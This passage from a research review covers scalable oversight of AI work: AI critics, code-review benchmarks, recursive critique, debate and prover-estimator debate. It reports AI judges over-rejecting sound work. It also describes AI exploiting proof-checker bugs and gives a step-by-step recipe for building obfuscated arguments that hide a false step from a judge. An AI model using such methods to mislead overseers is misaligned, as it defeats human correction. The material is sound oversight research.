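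There is also a small risk that the checker is wrong. According to Xena, Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let through a proof of something false, and people worry about AI systems exploiting such faults. About 45% of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, but none of the three retracted papers did. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the tests that Xena recommends on the rest of the code.

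Even a correct Lean proof of the right statement may not explain why the theorem is true. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case, because mathematicians who want to understand it need somebody to rewrite it in ordinary language. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

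## What have experiments with AI critics of code, answers and plans shown?

Most AI work comes without a Lean proof, so overseers of code, answers and plans have to rely on critics that comment in ordinary language. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to imitate criticisms that people had written, and tested them on summaries no longer than a paragraph.

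Each summary answered a question about a story or article. One question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. A summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned the setting is a video game, which the narrator reveals by calling the king "Minecraft Steve". No sentence in the summary reveals this omission, but the critic can find it by comparing the summary with the original story, since both are short. Omissions are much harder to find when the missing fact appears nowhere, as in Litvak's psychology papers.

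Saunders and colleagues then asked people to list the flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms in front of them. People with help found about 50% more flaws. The largest increases were in omissions and minor flaws, but they also found a greater number of serious flaws. Some summaries were written to mislead, with a hidden flaw known to the writer. People found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help led people to find more flaws with little loss of precision.

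### Flaws that a model recognizes but doesn't state

Experts sometimes sense that a paper is wrong without finding the mistake, and Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models do something similar. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In one, the model rated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower rating. In the other, the model criticized each answer, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If choosing by rating gives better answers than choosing by criticism, the model can recognize flaws that it doesn't put into words.

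Choosing summaries by the ratings gave better answers, and the advantage was about the same for small and large models. OpenAI concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

The results on simpler tasks don't fit the idea that critics comment mainly on details because the flaws they leave unstated are mostly structural. The ratings also did better than the criticisms on 3-SAT, which is k-SAT, the problem in Deolalikar's paper, with three variables in each condition. Flaws there are very local, since the critic only has to name one condition that the proposed answer fails to meet. The criticisms did better than the ratings on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues also suspect that the ratings of summaries partly reflect writing style. A model could learn that a certain style tends to go with careless work, and rate such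 answers correctly without detecting any particular flaw.

### CriticGPT and its human partners

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT. To get hard-to-find bugs, they asked contractors to insert ones that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred the AI's more than 80% of the time. On errors that a model had made itself, they preferred the AI's 63% of the time.

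McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also didn't know some programming libraries, and some of the bugs were difficult.

As with AI reviews of papers, longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. To adjust this balance, the researchers sampled 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest score. The score was a predicted human rating plus a bonus for each passage the critique quoted. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. It presumably also favors a critique that raises four separate points over one that develops a single objection to the whole program.

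Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than the critiques of contractors working alone. They often deleted comments and less often added any. So the contractors mainly improved precision, and they would probably miss a flaw that CriticGPT had missed.

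CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless for use in training ChatGPT. When it objected to an answer, a second contractor who read the objection found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% figure covers only answers it objected to.

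The programs in these tests were short, and the researchers left out bugs that spread over many lines, so the results are good evidence only that AI critics can find local errors.

### Long answers with known errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to difficult questions, with expert notes on which are sound and what is wrong with the rest. A critic has to say whether a solution is flawed and, if so, identify the error. A Claude model then decides whether the critic and the expert described the same error. In the table, the first score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall in identifying sound solutions.

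| Material | Telling sound from flawed (best model) | Identifying the error (best model) | Identifying the error (human experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Questions that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| The same, with the right verdict for the wrong reasons | not tested | 40% | 26% |
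| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban (an invented language), sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The first two scores use different scales, so the drop between them means little. The differences between models are more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether a solution was flawed but worse at explaining why. OpenAI's o3 did best on the medical, science and programming material. The Claude models were good at explaining errors in the legal material, where GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher.

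Recchia and colleagues also gave o3 the correct solutions to the science questions alongside the flawed ones. It then identified 79% of the errors, compared with 69% for the best model without this help. So part of the difficulty is noticing an error, since a model can describe it once it has a correct solution for comparison.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Models and human annotators often missed the subtle errors in these arguments. A critic that already knows the right verdict may too readily accept an argument that reaches it. But human experts disagreed so much on this test that some of the answers may be ambiguous.

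The notes in *FindTheFlaws* don't separate local errors from structural flaws. Some give the first step that contains an error, but not whether a reader could see the error from that step alone or would have to compare it with one ten steps earlier. Others label each sentence as correct or flawed, which leaves no obvious place to record an omission, such as a surgeon's answer that doesn't mention an allergy. Researchers could probably classify many of the errors as local or structural by reading the experts' descriptions and checking how much of the solution each one refers to.

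### Critics of critics

If a critique is too technical for an overseer to judge, another critic can review it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this makes the overseer's job easier. Two people answer a question and show their reasoning. A third person compares the answers, explains which reasoning is better, and gives their own answer. Two of these critiques then go to a second-level critic, who does the same, and two second-level critiques go to a third-level critic. Each critic can see the question and all the earlier work.

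When people filled every role, accuracy rose at each level. On high-school mathematics, it went from 66% for the original answers to 83%, then 91%, then 94%. On a difficult English reading test, it went from 49% to 58%, then 61%, then 67%.

A higher-level critic draws on several people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared it with a vote among lower-level critics that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, second-level critics scored 91% and a vote among first-level critics scored 87%. But in three of the five tasks, the second level's advantage over the vote was about one percentage point or less. Much of the improvement from higher-level criticism may therefore come from pooling several opinions.

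The researchers then had people judge the work of two AI models that were better than they were at answering the questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging, by up to 8.6 percentage points. Their accuracy was lower at the third level than at the second in three of four cases, but only by one to three questions out of 64, which could easily be chance.

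AI critics gained much less from moving to higher levels of critique. On hard questions, when both answers it was given were wrong, a first-level critic using Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer about 1% of the time. Google's Gemma 2 9B did so 14% of the time. At the second and third levels, both models gave the right answer less than 5% of the time when both inputs were wrong.

Wen and colleagues suggest that higher levels shift people's attention from specific details to more abstract principles. They may be right, but they measured only accuracy, time and confidence, and a multiple-choice question has little overall argument to judge. The AI results suggest the opposite risk, that a higher-level critic may mostly choose among the points earlier critics noticed. In the six-sentence safety argument, two first-level critics might disagree about whether the arithmetic was right. A second-level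 critic could settle that dispute correctly and still not notice that the tests took place in support chats and not on servers.

### Bugs that span several files

Programmers usually submit a change to a project for review before it becomes part of the code. A reviewer can see some bugs in the changed lines alone, but others only by looking at the rest of the file or at other files. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, had experienced engineers check 1,505 review comments on 200 changes and label how much code a reviewer would need to see to make each one. This table gives the share of these comments that each model also made when it saw only the change, its title and its description:

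| Model | Changed lines are enough | Whole file needed | Rest of the project needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 41% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 25% | 21% |

Every model did best on the most local defects, as the simple claim predicts. But without seeing the rest of the project, GPT-5.2 found 43% of the defects labeled as requiring it. It may have guessed, the description may have contained what it needed, or some labels may be wrong. Most of the comments on the list came from AI models, so defects that no model noticed are probably underrepresented.

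Automatically retrieving related code for the models didn't remove the pattern. When the models ran as agents that could search the project themselves, four of the five found a larger share of the project-wide defects than of the most local ones. But the agents made far fewer comments, and none found more than 17% of the defects in any category. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents focused on other files and neglected the change itself. Their figures for the Claude agent are inconsistent, because its overall recall of 10% is lower than its recall in each of the three categories.

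Showing a model more code can make its reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that all eight models did worse with more context, finding fewer of the issues human reviewers had raised, and that no model found more than 31% of those issues. A 2,000-token prompt with the change and a summary worked better than a 2,500-token prompt with fuller context. Since the prompts were close in length, how the material was organized probably mattered more than how much there was. OpenAIReview's running summary may help with research papers for the same reason.

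*CR-Bench* (2026), by contrast, describes AI reviewers as effective on "structural" defects and on defects in how parts of a system connect. However, "structural" there refers to the cause of a bug, and such a bug might be visible in a few lines. The reviewers also found serious defects more often than minor ones, which is evidence that they notice more than trivia. They had trouble with defects that depended on information outside the code change.

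A later version, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), reports that the best systems found about one third of known defects. It also shows that precision alone can be misleading, since 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful but the tool found only 8% of the defects.

### Design decisions

Code can work correctly and still be badly designed. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change that must erase a large block of memory. One function does this quickly, while another pauses regularly so that other tasks can run. Both erase the memory, so there is no bug to find, and the better choice depends on the size of the block and how the system is configured.

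Zhou and colleagues collected 79 design trade-offs that human reviewers had raised about proposed changes to Linux. They then tested six AI reviewing systems, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna and instructed to look for trade-offs. The systems found between 23% and 36% of the trade-offs, with partial matches counted as half. Instructions alone weren't enough here, although they had helped a great deal in the AAAI test on research papers.

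The researchers' own system reached 41%. It searches a library of past design decisions, each with the alternatives and the reasons for the choice, and checks whether those reasons apply to the new code. Giving a standard coding agent the raw emails from past reviews barely changed its recall. The library therefore seems useful, although the procedure for planning and checking a review improved the system's combined score for precision and recall the most.

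Human reviewers would get full marks on this test because they supplied the answers. A different group of Linux developers might have raised other trade-offs, just as two referees of the same paper make mostly different criticisms. *The End of Code Review* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that people who review individual changes overwhelmingly comment on surface defects and style, and that teams should protect a program's overall design through design documents and separate reviews. If the paper is right, AI reviewers may judge design poorly but no worse than the people they replace.

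### Instructions and planned actions

Many software projects now include instruction files that tell AI agents how to work on the code. These files are closer to plans than to programs. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI agents reviewed such files with access to the whole project, and raised only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. For ordinary code, the paper cites recall of 20% to 77% for single tools, depending on the benchmark.

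The agents did best on outdated instructions, finding 6% to 7% of those problems. A reviewer can spot these by comparing the instructions with the project, even if the relevant file is far away. Most of the other concerns required background knowledge that developers had never written down. Whether the needed information is written down may therefore matter more than how far it is from the text being reviewed.

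*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested six AI judges on planned actions. When the judges read longer sequences, they caught more errors but also rejected more sound sequences. They were best at telling sound sequences from faulty ones when they read only one or two actions at a time. This was largely because they couldn't see the results of earlier actions in a sequence. When the researchers supplied those results to one judge in an online shopping test, its rejections of sound eight-action sequences fell from 94% to 29%.

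Detailed records of completed steps can also make an AI overseer stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI overseers 19 compliance tasks and records of the steps another model claimed to have taken. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible, and the overseers caught nearly all the errors. But more detailed records led some of them to reject more sound answers. When the evidence wasn't labelled with the option it concerned, the overseers cited an inability to connect the evidence to the option in about 60% of these false alarms.

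## Can debate settle a whole argument by examining one step?

The critics in these experiments mostly commented on a piece of work, and no one replied. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, and each tries to refute the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. They hoped that a judge could reach the right verdict on a very long argument by examining only the point where the debaters end up disagreeing.

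One example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debaters don't discuss the beaches or the weather, because neither expects to win on those points.

Bob's recommendation leaves out the passport problem, so the judge could not have found the problem by studying it. Alice could raise it because she knew about it. Debate can therefore expose a structural flaw that isn't visible in the text, as long as the opponent knows of the flaw and the judge can understand it once someone points it out.

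### Following one branch of an argument

Irving and colleagues explain the method more exactly with the problem of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Bob knows this. Alice has to divide her count into smaller ones, and Bob chooses which to dispute:

- Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 16.
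- She claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 12.
- She claims one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 10.
- She claims that 9 is prime and 10 isn't. Bob disputes the claim about 9.

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's numbers add up at each stage and that 9 is 3 × 3. Alice loses, although the judge never looked at most of the range. Each split halves what remains, so a debate about the first billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

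Alice can't get rid of the error by dividing the numbers differently. If her total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. If she had started with the right answer and counted correctly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

The small verdict about the number 9 can stand for the whole count because several assumptions hold:

- The parts determine the whole. If both halves are right, so is the total.
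- Bob can tell which part is false at every split.
- Bob wants to win, and is about as capable as Alice.
- Alice has to stand by what she has already claimed.
- The judge decides the last question correctly, and understands that one false part is enough to defeat the total.

In an early experiment, honest debaters won more often when their opponents had to commit to a claim. Irving and colleagues had two AI debaters argue about which digit appeared in a handwritten image. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. When given six random pixels instead, it identified the digit 59% of the time. The honest debater won on 89% of the images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but on only 74% when the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit.

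A judge learns more from a debate when Alice loses than when she wins. If the judge finds that the last step is false, Alice's argument has failed. If the step is true, the judge has learned only that Bob's chosen objection was wrong, and a better opponent might have chosen another. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, similarly told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent would have raised the relevant criticisms. Training models on many debates is meant to teach them to raise those criticisms.

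Judges may also have trouble checking the last step of a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about one simple inference. The judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what all the words mean. Because Alice said the lemma was the first mistake, she can't respond to Bob's defense by objecting to earlier statements instead.

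Irving and colleagues expected readers to worry that, in this example, a debater might slip in a statement that sounds logical but isn't, or that a judge who can follow only three statements at a time might get lost in a debate of 100. In theory, such a judge can still be good enough, just as a novice can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score.

They were also unsure about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater could summarize how the evidence adds up, and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition. It may not work when the judge has to weigh a drug's effect on blood pressure against its damage to the kidneys.

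### True claims that mislead together

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the game. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters make claims and can object to each other's claims. The debate then continues with just one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

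Under these rules, a debater had no good response to a set of true claims with a misleading implication. Suppose Alice makes the six-sentence argument that a model is safe to run servers because it passed 200 tests in support chats. Her facts are all correct, so Bob will lose if he has to dispute one of them.

Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round support. Bob can then accept all of Alice's facts but dispute whether they show that the model is safe. To defend the connection, Alice has to claim something like "a model that behaves well in support chats will behave well on servers", which Bob can attack like any other claim.

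This rule is debate's most direct answer to structural flaws, because it lets the debaters argue about how the parts of an argument relate. But the connection is harder to check here than in the counting example, where the judge could add two numbers. It depends on how models behave in different settings, and the debaters may need many more rounds to reach something the judge can check.

Another problem was that a word's meaning could shift during a debate. Suppose Alice claims early on that a company has backed up all its files, and later relies on being able to restore them. The rules let Bob question a copy of Alice saved when she made the claim, which doesn't know how the debate continued. He asks whether "backed up" means somebody has tried restoring the files. If the copy says yes, Bob can dispute the original claim. If it says no, he can quote that answer when Alice relies on restoring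 them.

Barnes and Christiano call this cross-examination. It forces Alice to settle on a meaning before she knows which one will help her. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so they suggested that a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate could answer the questions instead.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the flawed step. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false, but Bob can't tell which branch to dispute.

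Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that can show a number has such factors without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

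At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If he always knew which half to dispute, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, but factoring a number this size is far beyond either debater's ability. So he has to guess, and he loses if he disputes a true claim.

Splitting the argument into more pieces makes the honest debater's position worse. In a version described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the dishonest debater divides the whole range into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, so with a million intervals, a random guess has at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding a false one.

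The false claim concerns a single interval, but nobody can tell it is false by reading it. The test gives the honest debater good evidence against the argument, but it applies to the whole number, so the debater, like Deolalikar's early critics with their own evidence, has no particular step to dispute.

The honest debater can tell the judge that one of the claims about factors must be false, because the test shows that the number has factors, but can't say which claim it is. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof supporting the test must contain a mistake, although she can't say where it is either.

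Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. They were more worried about arguments that don't look so suspicious, and gave a recipe for constructing them:

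1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would help to support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of those points in the same way, and keep going.

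The recipe spreads the doubt over more and more claims. Suppose Alice has to defend the false statement that a bridge can carry a certain truck. She claims that the north cable bears over half the load, and that if it does, the bridge can carry the truck. If she is right about the cable, her if-then claim is false, because the bridge can't carry the truck. If she is wrong about the cable, the if-then claim counts as true in formal logic, because its first part is false. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and a debater who doesn't know the load on the cable can only guess which.

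Alice can split each of these claims the same way. She then has four claims, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each has less than a 0.1% chance. If the judge asks Bob about any one of them, he has to admit it is almost certainly true.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every claim.

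Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all arguments of this form would distrust some honest ones. An expert may reach an answer quickly through experience and then need many steps to justify it to a beginner. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each argument had around 30 claims and was still less than half complete. Where they had reached final claims, the honest and dishonest probabilities were often so close that the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

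Honest and dishonest arguments look alike to the judge. One debater presents a complicated argument, and the other insists that it contains a mistake but can't point to one. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument in a debate only if it is short enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it contains many flaws.

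This conclusion rests on worked examples, not on a measured success rate. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the planted flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

The problem disappears if Alice writes out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then points to a faulty step, and the judge examines only that one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can work even when the dishonest debater has far more computing power. But someone has to produce and check the full argument, which may be impossibly long if an AI has learned shortcuts that people can't follow.

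Another option discussed in the essay is to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice to find a factor of the product. If it couldn't, Alice probably had no basis for her claims about the factors of RSA-2048. But for some problems, Bob can't produce a realistic test question whose answer he knows.

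### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

Alice, the prover, answers the main question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim under debate is true. Alice then breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates their probabilities, including how they depend on one another. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim until the judge decides one small question directly.

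In each round before the last, the score depends on whether Bob's new estimates agree with his previous one. If they imply that the previous estimate was too high, and Alice predicted this, she takes points from Bob. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates. Later rounds are worth more, so if Bob lies at first and then switches to the truth, Alice can gain more from exposing the inconsistency than she lost earlier.

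Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of them is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is probably only one percentage point too low. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his typical error falls to about 0.01 points. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

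But Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. Suppose Alice offers a proof with 100 correct steps. Bob again gives each step a 99% chance of being correct and says exactly one is false, which would make the proof invalid. He is completely wrong about the proof but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice gains very little by correcting him.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can promise success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. This must hold no matter how the errors are related. If a proof needs all 100 of its steps to be correct, ρ is 100, because the steps' chances of error can add up.

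Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is only that most of the studies support it. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, and ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

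Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, she can guarantee herself a certain average score by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she often gives false answers, Bob can keep her score below that average using not much more computation than she does. This second result doesn't require stability. Together, the results mean Alice does best to answer nearly every question correctly, provided that stable arguments are available and both debaters play well.

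These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The computation Bob's strategy requires also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice would have to present only a few at a time. The proof uses the right answers to construct his strategy, so it shows that the strategy exists but not that training would find it. An earlier version of the paper used a mistaken definition of stability that led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

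If Alice has only an unstable argument, she will usually lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones. They suggest future systems could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### Whether this solves the problem

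*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the work on a forum. In response, Barnes praised the work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then many honest arguments fail too. She didn't think the new protocol handled the examples in her original report. The stability condition also excludes arguments in which small errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct.

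Irving agreed, and said he hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, was less convinced. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation only has to stop honest debaters from winning, not let dishonest ones win. Most people familiar with the problem presumably didn't know this, so the result should change their views considerably.

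Pfau's point matters to an overseer because getting no answer is usually better than trusting a false one. But Barnes is right that the method is useful only if true conclusions often have stable arguments, and nobody knows how often they do. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, which may be hard to tell if, for instance, three studies rely on the same measurements.

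Barnes also acknowledged reasons for optimism. Her recipe might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

### Debates about long stories

Most early experiments with judges used questions about long stories. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates failed to improve judges' accuracy in two studies from 2022. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions.

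*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants in such comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the judges' errors with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage the other side wants to leave out.

Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the story. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the story. So some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it. Finding evidence could still help with structural flaws, such as a contradiction between distant pages, but the questions in these studies were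 about what happened in a story, not whether an argument was sound.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on scientific and technological topics outside their expertise, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. With only two options, 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

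### Debates about code and logic

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model critiqued it. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

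The table shows how much better the judge did with debate than with consultancy, on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
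| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three cases where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. It helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since there were only five pairs of models. The last two gains in the table are not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt.

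Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which the critic changed the verdict. A program had to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program checked only that the requested total was at least n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and judged the program correct. The critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge confirmed that the program would accept a total of 3 for three points, when the minimum is 5.

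In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the objection on the grounds that the code treated 0 as a special case. The code did not, and the judge could have found this by reading it.

In the three cases where debate helped, removing everything after the critic's first message left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit with fewer messages. Later rounds might still be useful for training, which this experiment didn't test.

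In theory, debate works by following a disagreement through many levels, but these critics could usually raise a checkable objection in one message. That may be because the problems were short and many of the flaws were local. The mistake in the program with the wrong minimum, for example, was in a single test. In a debate over a 90-page safety report, the debaters might need several rounds to establish what "safe" means and which tests support the conclusion before the judge has a small question to decide.

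Debate may also fail when a flawed argument reaches a true conclusion. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, and a critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong. An overseer who wants to know whether the argument is sound would have to ask the judge that instead.

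Elasky and colleagues hope debate will help with flaws such as a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or an inconsistency between sections of a long document, but they haven't tested it on either. The critic would have to notice such a flaw before the judge could consider it. If both copies of a model overlook the same missing premise, neither will raise it, however many rounds they have.

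## How can a reviewer reconstruct an argument before judging it?

A missing premise is easier to notice after somebody has written down the premises around it. In argument reconstruction, the reviewer does this before giving a verdict. A person or an AI critic could follow these steps:

1. State the conclusion exactly, with any numbers and conditions it needs.
2. List the premises that the author gives.
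3. Record which claims support which others.
4. Add the premises that the author relies on but never states.
5. Ask what each link needs in order to hold.
6. Look for evidence that ought to exist but doesn't appear.
7. Apply the same form of argument to another subject, and see whether it proves something false.

Reviewers will often have to go back a step. For example, they may not realize how vague the conclusion is until they try to connect the evidence to it.

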